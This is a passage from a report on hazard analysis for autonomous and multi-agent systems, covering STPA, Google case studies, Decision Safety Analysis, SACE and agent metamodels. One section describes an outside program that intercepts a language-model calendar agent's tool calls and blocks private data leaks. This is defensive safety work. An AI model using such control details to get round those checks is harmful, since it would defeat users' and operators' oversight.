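|---|---|---|
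| Blocklist | Forbids an action | Private data may not flow into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires an action | The agent must email each attendee once after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits an action without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

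A program outside the agent would intercept every tool call and apply these rules before the call runs, so safety would not depend on the language model following them. The user would have to confirm only decisions that could lead to a loss, because people who receive too many requests for confirmation tend to stop reading them.

The intercepting program needs information about which data is private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose adding compulsory labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Every tool would declare its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how trustworthy its output is. The guarantee holds only if these labels are correct. If a tool marks a private title as public, the program will let the title through.

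### What the formal check covers

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model represents the tools, the messages between them, their labels and the steps of a run. One condition, `private_leak`, becomes true if private data reaches a tool not authorised to receive it. The Alloy Analyzer searches every possible run up to a fixed size for one that makes such a condition true.

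Without the rules, the analyzer quickly found runs in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found none. It still found useful runs, in which the agent created an event, rescheduled it and emailed the participants without a leak. This matters because a rule that blocked every email would also have prevented leaks.

The search is exhaustive only within its bounds. If the limit were ten steps, the search would miss a leak that needed eleven. Doshi and colleagues do not state the limit they used. They describe a check for leaks but do not report a separate one for SPEC2. The check also covers a model of the tools, not a working agent, because the program that would intercept real calls is still only planned.

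### A control structure for the calendar agent

The steps published by Doshi and colleagues go straight from values and losses to requirements, without a control structure, which is the part of STPA that exposes missing feedback. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) drew one for software that recommends hiking trails. They had planned a dashboard for monitoring the system, but when they analysed the controls, they found that nothing ensured an operator would look at it regularly.

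A control structure for the calendar agent could look like this (it is an illustration, as is the table of unsafe actions below, and neither comes from Doshi and colleagues):

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The agent | Requests, approvals and refusals | The agent's questions and reports |
| Intercepting program | The agent's tool calls | Block, require, allow, ask the user | Labels and the record of earlier calls |
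| Agent | The calendar | `update_event` | `list_events` |
| Agent | What attendees know about an event | `send_email` | None |

The last row shows a gap in the agent's feedback. Doshi and colleagues suggest that an agent is useful here because it can negotiate by email, but none of its three tools lets it read a reply. If Bob answers that 3 p.m. is impossible, the agent will not find out unless the calendar records his answer.

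Three hazards are enough for a short list of unsafe control actions. H1 is that someone has private details they should not see. H2 is that an attendee has wrong information about an event. H3 is that an event is scheduled for a time when someone who is needed cannot attend.

| Kind | `update_event` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves two events at the same time (H3) | The agent changes an event but does not tell an attendee (H2) |
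| Given when unsafe | The new time clashes with an attendee's other plans (H3) | The email contains details of an event that the recipient does not attend (H1) |
| Wrong time or order | The agent moves a meeting after an attendee has set off for it (H2) | The email announces a change before the calendar accepts it, and the change then fails (H2) |
| Stopped too soon | Does not apply to a single call | The agent emails some of the attendees and then stops (H2) |

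REQ1 and REQ2 deal mainly with the emails and barely cover the calendar changes. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could move a high-priority meeting by mistake, but neither requirement prevents this. The table suggests a third requirement, that the agent must check whether the people needed at a meeting are free before moving it. The agent would need another tool to check this.

The table also shows a fault in SPEC2, which requires emails after every call to `update_event`, even a call that fails. If the calendar rejected a new time, the agent would still have to announce it. The rule should apply only after the calendar confirms the update. It should also cover people whom the update removes from an event. SPEC2 does not require the agent to tell them, because they are no longer attendees, so they may still turn up.

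In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst examines why the agent would put the reason for the change in an email. One likely cause is that `list_events` returns the details of every event, so the text the model uses to write to Bob includes the private appointment. That text may not indicate what Bob is allowed to know. A suitable remedy, which Doshi and colleagues mention, is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

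### When one rule forbids what another requires

Read strictly, the two specifications conflict even in the simple case of Bob's meeting. Let a be the private appointment, m the meeting and t the new time. The agent chose t because of both events, so t is derived from both:

R(t) ⊆ R(a) ∩ R(m) = {user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

Bob is not in this set, so SPEC1 forbids the agent from telling him the new time, but SPEC2 requires it to email him about the change. If privacy always takes priority, Bob may arrive at noon for a meeting that has moved, but always prioritising notification lets the agent send private data whenever it changes an event.

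Ranking the rules therefore does not solve the problem. The designers have to decide which piece of information the user may release, and Doshi and colleagues allow for this by letting the user confirm privacy labels. When the agent asks about moving the meeting, it can also ask for permission to tell Bob the new time without giving a reason. If the user agrees, R(t) becomes {user, Bob}. The agent can then fill in a fixed email template that has fields for the meeting's title, place and new time, but none for an explanation.

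The order of these steps also matters. If the agent moves the meeting before asking about the email, Bob isn't told of the change until the user replies. The intercepting program should refuse the update until the agent has a permitted email ready for every attendee. If the user does not answer, the meeting stays at noon and the agent reports the clash again. Bob can still infer that the user has something else to do at noon, and the designers should decide whether that is acceptable.

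### STPA at Google

Google began using STPA in 2020, and its engineers have described two cases in detail. The first is a system that copies road closures from an outside supplier to Google Maps. Klein and colleagues explain that the supplier sends a series of complete lists. A program compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the differences to the map.

Suppose the second list adds a closure on 25th Street, but the command to mark it has no effect. The third list also contains the closure, so the program finds no difference between the two lists and never resends the command. Drivers continue to see an open road. In the program's process model, the map matches the previous list, and the program gets no feedback from the map to correct this. Klein and colleagues stress that every component works as designed, although the scenario begins with a lost command.

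The engineers found the flaw before it caused an incident, and the remedy was to feed the closures actually shown on the map back to the program. The analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time, and Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the flaw after release would have taken months. That estimate is rough and concerns an incident that never happened, and an experienced reviewer might have noticed the flaw without STPA.

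The other case is an outage in 2021. According to Google's account, published by USENIX, a program automatically reduces the computing resources reserved for a service when the service does not use them all. Reducing the reservation below what the service needs is an obvious unsafe control action. Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated reductions, but less to the complicated measurements it relied on.

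Before the outage, the program received a false measurement for a critical service and calculated a reservation far below the service's actual use. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the delay didn't help because the system never told anyone the change was pending. The change then took effect and caused a significant outage. The engineers may have chosen this example with the help of hindsight, since the account describes the analysis and the outage together.

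Google reports that each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time and that its analyses have found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to trouble. It does not report how many would have caused an outage, or how many an ordinous design review would have caught. The type of finding that recurs is more persuasive than the total. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that teams new to STPA frequently discover missing or inadequate feedback. In one diagram with only four boxes, they immediately saw that a controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. Software developers can easily overlook this kind of gap because they usually draw diagrams of how data moves, which do not distinguish commands from feedback.

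### A comparison with the older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. A controlled experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, supports only part of this. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different technique for each system.

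| Technique | Share of the safety requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but took the longest, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. It still produced about 23% of the requirements per hour, slightly more than the 21% for failure modes and effects analysis. The students had two hours for each task, so those using STPA may have run out of time.

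The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. Before rounding, its three shares add up to exactly 100%, so either no two techniques found the same requirement or, as seems more likely, the total counts duplicates more than once. In the latter case, the column measures how many requirements each technique produced, not how much of the danger it covered.

The types of requirement are a better measure, and beginners using STPA missed 30% of the types that it and the two older techniques found together. A team should therefore consider adding a failure analysis to STPA if it has the resources for both. However, the experiment produced only nine group reports, and Abdulkhaleq had worked with Leveson on a safety process based on STPA.

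### How much work it takes

The effort this analysis requires is a serious obstacle for small teams. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) notes that analysing a complex system, such as helicopter operations, can yield up to a few thousand requirements, and that there is little guidance on which to address first. Hong and colleagues listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards even for the modest trail recommender. They merged the hazards into 50 and designed controls for three of them.

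The method is also hard to learn. When Google offered a three-day workshop, the places filled within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Most of those who attended did not go on to analyse their own systems. Holthaus says beginners need guidance from someone experienced, especially in choosing how much detail to put in the control structure. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of the company's engineers discuss adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

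Defenders of STPA can answer that the analyst largely controls how much work the method takes. A typical diagram for one of Google's systems has only 10 to 15 boxes, and the analyst can add detail where the first round finds problems. Every requirement also traces to a loss, so a team can deal with the worst losses first. Language models can draft the long lists, as they did for Hong and colleagues, although *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that such a tool itself needs a safety analysis.

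The answer is most convincing for agents with a narrow task. The calendar agent has three tools, only two of which change anything, so its table of unsafe actions is short. Doshi and colleagues recommend narrow agents because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might be asked to do anything.

### How much depends on the analyst

Two competent analysts can draw different control structures for the same system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the analysts would probably also identify different hazards. The paper describes this as normal for methods that rely on judgement, and says that STPA is designed to make the judgements auditable, not to remove them.

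*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* compared STPA with two other methods and found that all three had only weak to moderate stability and accuracy in predicting risks. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, but the results are poor support for relying on a single analysis. Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023), in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, applied STPA to two kinds of industrial robot. They found little practical guidance and stressed the importance of precise wording.

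Pointing out that the analysis can be audited is a good reply only if someone audits it. A reviewer of the calendar agent's table, for example, could ask why it has no entry for an attendee whom the agent removes from a meeting. For a critical system, it is safer to have two teams draw the control structure separately and investigate every difference.

### Agents with no controller above them

Many agents meet as equals, although a control structure seems to need someone in charge. In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, Downes and Chung simulated an encounter between an unmanned aircraft and another aircraft, with neither commanding the other. Both followed the Rules of the Air, yet from one starting angle, about 900 metres apart, they came within 137 metres of each other. When the angle changed by nine degrees, the unmanned aircraft's emergency turn took over and the two came no closer than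 545 metres.

An analyst using STPA could have listed "the aircraft turns too late" as an unsafe control action. But the control structure contains no distances or speeds, so the analyst could not tell from it which angles are dangerous. Downes and Chung added a simulation of the movements for this reason, and designers of moving agents will usually need one too.

Leveson and Thomas allow controllers at the same level to share a process without controlling each other, so the absence of a superior is less of a problem than it seems. For two aircraft, the shared process is the distance between them. Each pilot or program influences it and needs feedback about what the other is doing. The analyst also does not have to be certain which messages are commands. Leveson and Thomas point out that analysts who record a command as feedback will miss it in the third step, but in the fourth they will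 still examine what happens when it is late or absent.

Combinations of actions are harder to analyse. A turn to the right may be safe if the other aircraft holds its course and dangerous if it turns left. With two agents, the analyst can treat the other agent's action as part of the situation, but the number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) provides a basis for extending the analysis to teams whose members coordinate, help one another and change who has authority over what.

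Designers can also reduce the number of combinations with a rule for the group. If each of ten satellites can move or stay where it is, there are 1,024 combinations. A rule that only one may move at a time leaves 11, but every satellite then needs reliable feedback about which one may move.

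## Analysing decisions in their operating context

A humanoid robot that helps residents in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory, but McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* that the two have different hazards. A shove that barely moves a factory worker could break a frail resident's hip. This difference can't be found in a description of the robot alone, because it depends on where the robot works.

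A group at the University of York, which includes McDermid and colleagues, has developed a safety process that runs alongside whatever design method a team already uses. Analysts list the decisions the agent must make and ask how each could cause harm in its operating context, meaning the places, conditions and situations in which it will work. The process needs no special notation, so a team can apply it to an agent designed with Gaia, Tropos or no agent-oriented methodology. Safety engineers from outside the design team can carry it out, and they can repeat it when the same robot moves to a new site. It also covers cases where the decision itself is the danger, such as the satellite planner's crossing routes.

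### What changes when no person decides

Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, model the way accidents happen as a cycle of four steps. A system senses its surroundings, understands them by building a model, decides what to do, and acts. Designers put barriers between the steps, such as checks by people or software, to stop an error from becoming an accident. Systems differ mainly in who carries out the two middle steps:

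| Kind of system | Who understands | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled | An operator, from what the sensors show | The operator |
| Conventional software | The software, with a person overseeing it | The person, or the software by rules that its designers fixed in advance |
| Autonomous | The system | The system, which chooses an action to suit its own model |

An autonomous system has no operator who can improvise. An office worker slows down at a blind corner or on a wet floor without being told, but a robot does so only if its designers have provided for it. The usual remedies for operators' bad decisions, such as training and supervision, no longer apply either, so unsafe decisions become a technical problem that the analysis of the system has to cover.

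According to *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023), a system that follows fixed rules may meet an event that no rule covers, whereas an autonomous one can still choose the best option by extrapolating from its view of the world. That advantage disappears if the view is wrong, as with the faulty process models that STPA looks for. Osborne and colleagues therefore compare the agent's view with the real situation at every decision.

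### A delivery robot at a blind corner

Osborne and colleagues tried their method, Decision Safety Analysis, on small robots that carry packages around a three-storey university building. The robots open doors and use the lift through the building management system. A central server allocates the deliveries, but each robot controls its own movements. The analysis has five steps:

1. **List the relevant features of the environment.** In the published example, these are a blind corner and a stationary object in the robot's path.
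2. **Find the decision points and the options at each.** The robot controls only its speed and direction, so it can continue, continue more slowly, take another route, or stop and wait. The analysts draw a flow chart that separates understanding ("is there a blind corner on the path?") from deciding what to do about it.
3. **Combine each option with the real situation and with the robot's belief about it.** "Belief" here just means what the robot's model contains.
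4. **Work out the outcome of each combination.** The analysts write the dangerous ones in a standard form: an operating scenario, the state of the environment, and a decision.
5. **Define mitigations.** A HAZOP helps here, but only on the parts of the flow chart that could contribute to a dangerous outcome.

The results for the corner look like this:

| Option | Corner exists, robot knows | Corner exists, robot does not know | No corner, robot believes there is one | No corner, robot knows |
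|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at current speed | Hazardous: collision | Hazardous | Safe, but only because of a planning error | Correct |
| Continue more slowly | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but reflects a planning error | Safe, but reflects a planning error |
| Take another route | Correct | Safe, but based on a wrong understanding | Safe, but reflects a planning error | Not listed |
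| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop | Not listed |

One hazardous scenario in the standard form is that the robot is travelling to its destination, approaches a blind corner with a stationary object in its path, and continues at its current speed. The robot can do this even when it has information about the corner, so an analyst who checked only its sensors would miss the hazard.

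Six safety requirements follow from the table:

- The robot must take blind corners into account when it plans a route.
- It must slow to 0.25 metres per second when it approaches one.
- It must give audible and visible warnings as it approaches.
- The building management system must enforce lower speeds near blind corners.
- The robot must be aware of the blind corners on its path.
- It must not detect blind corners that do not exist.

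The building management system can enforce a speed limit at a permanent corner, but not at a temporary one, such as one created when someone leaves a bag against a desk and blocks the robot's view. For temporary corners, Osborne and colleagues suggest that the robot use a depth camera to detect when it cannot see as far as it normally can there.

The last two requirements cannot yet be checked. No detector finds every corner without false alarms, and a more sensitive one will usually miss fewer corners but report more false ones. The designers therefore need a maximum rate for each kind of error. The speed limit also needs justification, because the table still lists continuing slowly as hazardous. Osborne and colleagues do not explain why 0.25 metres per second is slow enough, although they acknowledge that such limits are hard to set and depend on the robot's size, speed and brakes.

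The table also uses a single true-or-false value for the corner and the object together. This leaves out the case that makes blind corners dangerous in the first place, in which the robot knows about the corner but not about the object behind it. Separate values would cover it, at a price. With *k* options and *n* true-or-false features, there are

k · 2ⁿ · 2ⁿ = k · 4ⁿ

combinations of option, real situation and belief. Four options and one feature give 16, two features give 64, and five give 4,096.

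For the whole robot, the method produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building management system. Osborne and colleagues then compared it with a full HAZOP of every point in the flow charts, which took 834 lines of analysis and found no further requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the shorter method misses little on this system, but the same team did both analyses and did not report how many hours either took. The team also tried the method on only one kind of robot, in a building that its operators largely control.

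Dropping combinations with safe outcomes before the HAZOP saves work, but analysts can miss a hazard if they wrongly rate a combination as safe. For example, stopping at a real corner is rated safe but inefficient, yet a robot waiting in a narrow corridor could block people escaping a fire.

### From the operating context to the design

Decision Safety Analysis covers one part of a longer process. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out the rest in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, whose current version, 1.1, dates from July 2026. SACE assumes that the team already has an ordinary safety process, and adds what autonomy requires. It begins once there is a concept for the system and has eight stages, which the team repeats as the design develops:

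| Stage | What the designers receive |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | What the system may do on its own, where it may do it, and the situations it will meet there |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The decisions that could cause harm, with their circumstances |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Safety requirements on the behaviour of the whole system, and any tighter limits for use after a fault |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each subsystem, traced to the level above |
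| 5. Design | A reviewed design, with reasons for the main choices |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Dangerous failures that the chosen design could introduce, with remedies |
| 7. Operation outside the context | A way to recognise the boundary and a plan for what to do beyond it |
| 8. Verification | Evidence about whether the system meets its requirements |

The central document of the first stage is the operational domain model, which describes the conditions in which the system must be safe. A model for an office robot that lists only "walls" does not distinguish translucent walls, which some sensors cannot detect, and a model for a shuttle bus that lists only "people" does not distinguish children from adults. But each added feature multiplies the number of combinations to analyse. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every situation on a city street, and a hazardous situation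 missing from the list gets no specific remedy.

The second stage uses the decision tables. In one example, an autonomous insulin pump detects a rise in a patient's blood sugar but keeps the infusion rate the same. Hawkins and colleagues leave the pump's belief out of the written scenario because a wrong belief is only one possible cause. Designers then have to prevent the dangerous decision whatever led to it.

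In the third stage, the requirements describe behaviour that an outside observer could see. For example, an autonomous car must keep enough distance to react if the car in front brakes suddenly. Like the system-level constraints of Leveson and Thomas, this requirement does not refer to any specific component, such as the brakes. This stage can also include defining a reduced operating domain, which is a smaller set of conditions for use after a fault. A passenger shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors, for example, may continue to a safe place at low speed.

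The team also needs a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE does not supply. Hawkins and colleagues describe how hard it is to agree on one for cars. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether an autonomous car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority.

Stages four to six form a loop. The team divides the requirements among subsystems, designs the subsystems and looks for new dangers in the design. The car's distance requirement may now lead to a requirement for its brakes. On a shuttle, the team might find that the chosen cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so that the shuttle could drive too close to the footpath. Hawkins and colleagues use HAZOP here and suggest extra guide words, such as "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". If removing a danger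 changes the design, the team has to analyse the new design too.

### When the system leaves its context

An autonomous system may end up in conditions that its designers excluded. An agricultural robot might be safe in rain but not in snow, and has to decide what to do in sleet. In the seventh stage of SACE, designers add a safety margin. If a drone can fly safely in winds below 15 kilometres per hour with gusts up to 20, its software might set the wind limit at 12. Designers also choose a minimum-risk response for when the system is outside its operating context. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to that context by rising, but some systems can't return by their own actions, such as a car caught in a flash flood.

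Handing control to a person is often a poor response. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise an autonomous car's steering. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car would travel nearly a kilometre in that time. People are also bad at watching a system that rarely needs intervention, and they lose the skills they need to take over.

SACE describes these changes of control with four states, based on whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its domain. The system should never enter autonomous operation outside the domain. The guidance says that switching autonomous operation off there "should be safe", but does not add that someone must be ready to take over. Its own evidence on drivers suggests this condition is essential, so a team should add it.

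### What version 1.1 changed

Most of the changes in version 1.1 concern verification, the eighth stage. In the first version, Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) used a single log for the planned tests and proofs, the reasons for them and the record of the work. The new version has a separate plan, and the log records what the team did, when, who did it and any problems. A reviewer can now compare the plan with the log and find tests that the team planned but never ran.

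The team must also explain how its tests and proofs together provide enough evidence, and show that it carried them out in a trustworthy way. Hawkins and colleagues describe the remaining changes as minor. Version 1.1 therefore improves the evidence that a system meets its requirements more than it improves the search for hazards that produces those requirements.

### Which agent-oriented documents could supply SACE

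Hawkins and colleagues do not discuss agent-oriented methodologies. The following matching is an illustration of how a team could combine them, and does not come from the York group:

| What SACE needs | Document that could supply it | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and autonomous capabilities | Tropos models of actors and goals, or Gaia's roles model | In Gaia, the duties that people share or supervise |
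| Operational domain model | The environment model in the later version of Gaia | Physical conditions such as weather, lighting and floor surfaces, and people with no part in the task |
| Operating scenarios | Gaia's interaction model and liveness responsibilities | Chance encounters |
| Decision points and options | Alternatives in i* and Tropos diagrams | In Gaia, how an agent chooses what to do |
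| The agent's beliefs | Permissions in the role schema | Ways in which the information could be wrong |
| Design at each level | Gaia's agent, services and acquaintance models | Sensors and other hardware, with their known limits |
| Definition of "sufficiently safe" and the risks that stakeholders accept | None | Everything |
| Conditions outside the domain, and transitions across its boundary | None | Everything |

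Agent-oriented documents are most useful for the parts of SACE that concern what the system does, and least useful for those that concern the physical world. The last two rows are also the ones that designers can't fill in from their own knowledge, so they have to ask regulators, operators and the people at risk.

Results can go back into the design documents as well. For the delivery robot, the safety line of a Gaia role schema could contain

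approachingBlindCorner ⇒ speed ≤ 0.25 m/s

The requirement on the building management system belongs in another role, and the two roles need a protocol that lets one limit the other's speed. The schema has no place to record the hazardous scenario from which the number was derived, but a goal model does.

Gaia also produces rules for the whole group, which SACE barely uses. SACE covers a single autonomous system and treats any others as part of its surroundings. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a blind corner. A separate analysis of each could require both to stop, and they might then wait for each other indefinitely. Someone has to write a rule about which goes first. Osborne and colleagues plan to extend their method to several robots, but until then a team of robots needs group rules or a shared control structure as well as SACE.

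### Keeping the safety work and the design together

The process is easy to adopt because it does not depend on any notation. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* draws on SACE for a 2024 method of assessing railway systems at the concept stage, before anyone has spent much on them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on autonomous systems likewise wrote *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) to be independent of any particular development method, lifecycle or form of safety argument.

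The safety documents and the design may stop matching. Dehlinger and Lutz reduce this risk by writing their findings into the role schema. With SACE, a programmer may change a role without knowing which safety documents depend on it. SACE requires the team to trace requirements from level to level, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) report in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that it gives no detailed guidance on how to demonstrate this for machine-learning components. AMLAS, its companion guidance for those components, does not either. The criticism of SACE comes partly from its own lead author, Hawkins.

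The SACE guidance labels the minimum-risk strategy MM and the justification for it NN, but one of its instructions swaps the two labels. The mistake appears in both the 2022 version and the 2026 revision. A similar reference error in a real project could send a reviewer to the wrong evidence.

Some researchers connect the documents through software. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a method that builds development around a safety argument linked to system models, with an autonomous underwater vehicle as its case study. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) uses SysML, a standard modelling language, to connect a driving situation, such as passing parked vehicles, to the people it might affect. These links make changes easier to follow but reduce the independence, since everyone has to use compatible models. A small team could get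 much of the benefit by giving every role, decision and requirement a permanent identifier and checking the references automatically. This would catch missing links, but not swapped ones like those in Ribeiro's tables.

### What a safety case records

The main product of SACE is a safety case, drawn in the same Goal Structuring Notation that Hall-May and Kelly use for group rules. Regulators in some fields already ask for safety cases. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration requests them from infusion pump makers.

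SACE divides the argument into one part for operation inside the intended context and another for operation outside it. For the delivery robot, one line of the first part might run as follows (the design and test entries are illustrative):

| Part of the argument | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | This university building, as the operational domain model describes it |
| Main claim | The robot is sufficiently safe in this building |
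| Claim about a scenario | The risk from an object behind a blind corner is acceptably low |
| Requirement | The robot slows to 0.25 m/s when it approaches a blind corner |
| Design | A depth camera detects temporary corners, and the building management system enforces the limit at permanent ones |
| Evidence | Tests at both kinds of corner, with objects at different distances |

If an engineer replaces the camera, a reviewer can work upwards from the design entry to find the claims in doubt and the tests to repeat. If the university lends the robot to a hospital, the context no longer applies, and the reviewer must reconsider every claim that depends on it. SACE also identifies parts of the argument that need separate support, such as the claim that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough.

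A safety case can also mislead. The 2018 study of practitioners lists published criticisms, including confirmation bias, weak guidance and poor treatment of uncertainty. The Nimrod safety review is an example of confirmation bias.

In safety case templates that the consultancy Adelard produced for Britain's defence science laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) try to counter the bias by recording "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test in which the robot hit a box behind a corner. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false, as when every test took place in an empty corridor. The engineers have to answer each defeater with a new argument, better evidence or a change to the design.

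The templates also cover changes to a system, with separate claims that an agreed change is adequate and that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly. This would help keep the safety case consistent with the design, provided that someone updates both. SACE covers only the work before deployment, so the operator has to make someone responsible for the safety case once the agent is running.

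## Can a multi-agent system be defined consistently enough to analyse?

A reviewer can check a safety case for a delivery robot only if the engineers agree on which parts belong to the system, where it ends and how its parts affect one another. Agent-oriented methodologies differ on all three. They define terms such as "agent", "role", "goal" and "environment" differently, so two teams that analyse one system with different methods may not be analysing the same thing. Some kinds of hazard analysis depend on these terms more than others. The failure tables of Dehlinger and Lutz require Gaia's role schema, whereas an analyst can use STPA without adopting any agent-oriented method.

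### Four words in three methods

ADELFE, a method for designing systems that adapt while they run, is a useful third case beside Gaia and Tropos. The table draws on a comparison in *Agent-oriented software engineering* (Bernon, Cossentino and Pavón, 2005) and on the Tropos developers' own definitions in *Tropos* (Bresciani, Perini and colleagues, 2004).

| Word | Gaia | Tropos | ADELFE |
|---|---|---|---|
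| Agent | Something that plays one or more roles | One kind of actor, a term that also covers people, organisations and even roles | Something that pursues a local goal, tries to cooperate and ignores what the whole system is for |
| Role | Responsibilities, permissions, activities and interactions | An abstract description of how an actor behaves in some context | No such concept |
| Goal | No separate concept for a single agent's goal; liveness responsibilities come closest | What an actor wants, with or without a clear test of success | Local to each agent |
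| Environment | The resources that agents may use, and the actions they may take on them | No separate concept; the people and organisations around the software are actors | Physical objects and the other agents |

ADELFE gives an analyst no role schema to work through, but it does provide a list of ways in which cooperation breaks down. *FAML* (Beydoun, Low and colleagues, 2009) gives seven: incomprehension, ambiguity, incompleteness, unproductiveness, concurrency, conflict and uselessness. ADELFE's agents are supposed to detect and resolve these situations themselves, but an analyst could also use them as guide words. For example, "concurrency" suggests two robots entering a narrow corridor together. The list is weaker on dangers to outsiders, since two robots can cooperate well and still run into a visitor.

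Methods also draw the boundary of the system in different places. In their case study of a cultural information service for the Italian province of Trentino, Bresciani and colleagues model citizens and visitors as actors with goals, just like the software. An online guide to Gaia's steps, *Task: Identify Environment Model*, recommends representing the environment as variables that agents can read or change. A person is hard to represent in such a list, except as the source of a variable's value.

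The methods represent interactions differently too. Designers list protocols in Gaia and draw dependencies in Tropos, while ADELFE also allows for agents affecting each other through their surroundings. If one robot leaves a crate in another's path, the robots have exchanged no message, so a table of protocols would not include this interaction.

Even specialists have trouble keeping track of these differences. Beydoun and colleagues report an evaluation in which all ten methods, including ADELFE, distinguish the system's goals from the agents' goals, but later in the same paper they write that ADELFE has no concept of a system goal.

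### Attempts at a common metamodel

A metamodel is a model of the concepts that a method uses. In Gaia's metamodel, for example, an agent can play several roles. Object-oriented programmers broadly agree on what an object is, which helps them share tools and designs. *An Overview of Current Trends in European AOSE Research* (2005) argues that the lack of a similar agreement about agents prevents developers from combining pieces of different methods into one that suits their project.

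Bernon and colleagues belonged to a working group of AgentLink, a European network for agent research, that tried to define multi-agent systems consistently. The group studied six methods. It agreed that an agent can act, controls its own behaviour, communicates with other agents and perceives its environment, and that a role is an abstraction of part of an agent's social behaviour. It drafted a diagram connecting these concepts, but did not finish defining "organisation" and postponed discussing goals. It had no room to debate "environment" properly, so it settled on anything that an agent can perceive or interact with. The system's boundary, which a hazard analyst needs early on, was therefore among the least settled parts of the draft.

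FAML, published four years later, went further. Beydoun and colleagues collected common concepts from the literature, reconciled their definitions and separated what designers specify from what exists while the system runs. They then compared the result with existing metamodels and methods in four rounds, which added six, three, six and no new concepts. They describe this as a declining rate and a sign that FAML is nearly complete, but the third round added as many concepts as the first. The last round, against Tropos and a method called INGENIAS, is also a weak test, because people who had helped create those two metamodels also helped create FAML.

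FAML is broad partly because it leaves definitions loose. Some researchers treat a task as an indivisible unit of behaviour and others as something that agents can break up, so FAML defines it as a specification of a piece of behaviour, which allows both views. This is sensible for a common language but awkward for safety, because two designers who both follow FAML could disagree about whether a task can stop halfway, as the dangerous move did in the satellite example. FAML also omits ADELFE's rules of cooperation and has no direct counterpart to the Tropos actor.

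The Object Management Group (OMG), which maintains the UML modelling language, tried to create a formal standard. *Three Forthcoming Agent Technology Standards from the OMG* (2008) announced a request for proposals for an agent metamodel, and Odell (2012), in *OMG Agent Standardization*, described the standard as still in progress. The *Agent Platform Special Interest Group* web page, still online in 2026, lists the request as unfinished work, though the page is undated and may be unmaintained.

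The methods adopted metamodelling but not a common metamodel. *Understanding Agent-Oriented Software Engineering methodologies* (Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández, 2015) lists the notations of 13 methods, and neither AgentLink's draft nor FAML is among them. Most of the methods had their own metamodels by then, because developers can generate diagram editors from a metamodel automatically.

### What industry was missing

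In their 2015 survey, Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández did not attribute the slow industrial uptake of agent methods mainly to the methods' vocabulary, even though Gómez-Sanz had co-authored FAML. They compared the methods with nine phases in the life of software, from feasibility study to retirement. Most of the work concerned requirements, design and implementation. Only INGENIAS had an entry for maintenance, and no method had one for retirement.

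These gaps matter for safety because a description that was accurate at the design stage can become false after a few repairs. INGENIAS has techniques for updating the model when the code changes. Most of the others offer little help with this, so an analyst who returns after a year might be working from a description that no longer matches the system. Retiring software can also be dangerous, as in Google's example of an old program that still needed a supporting service after someone had shut that service down.

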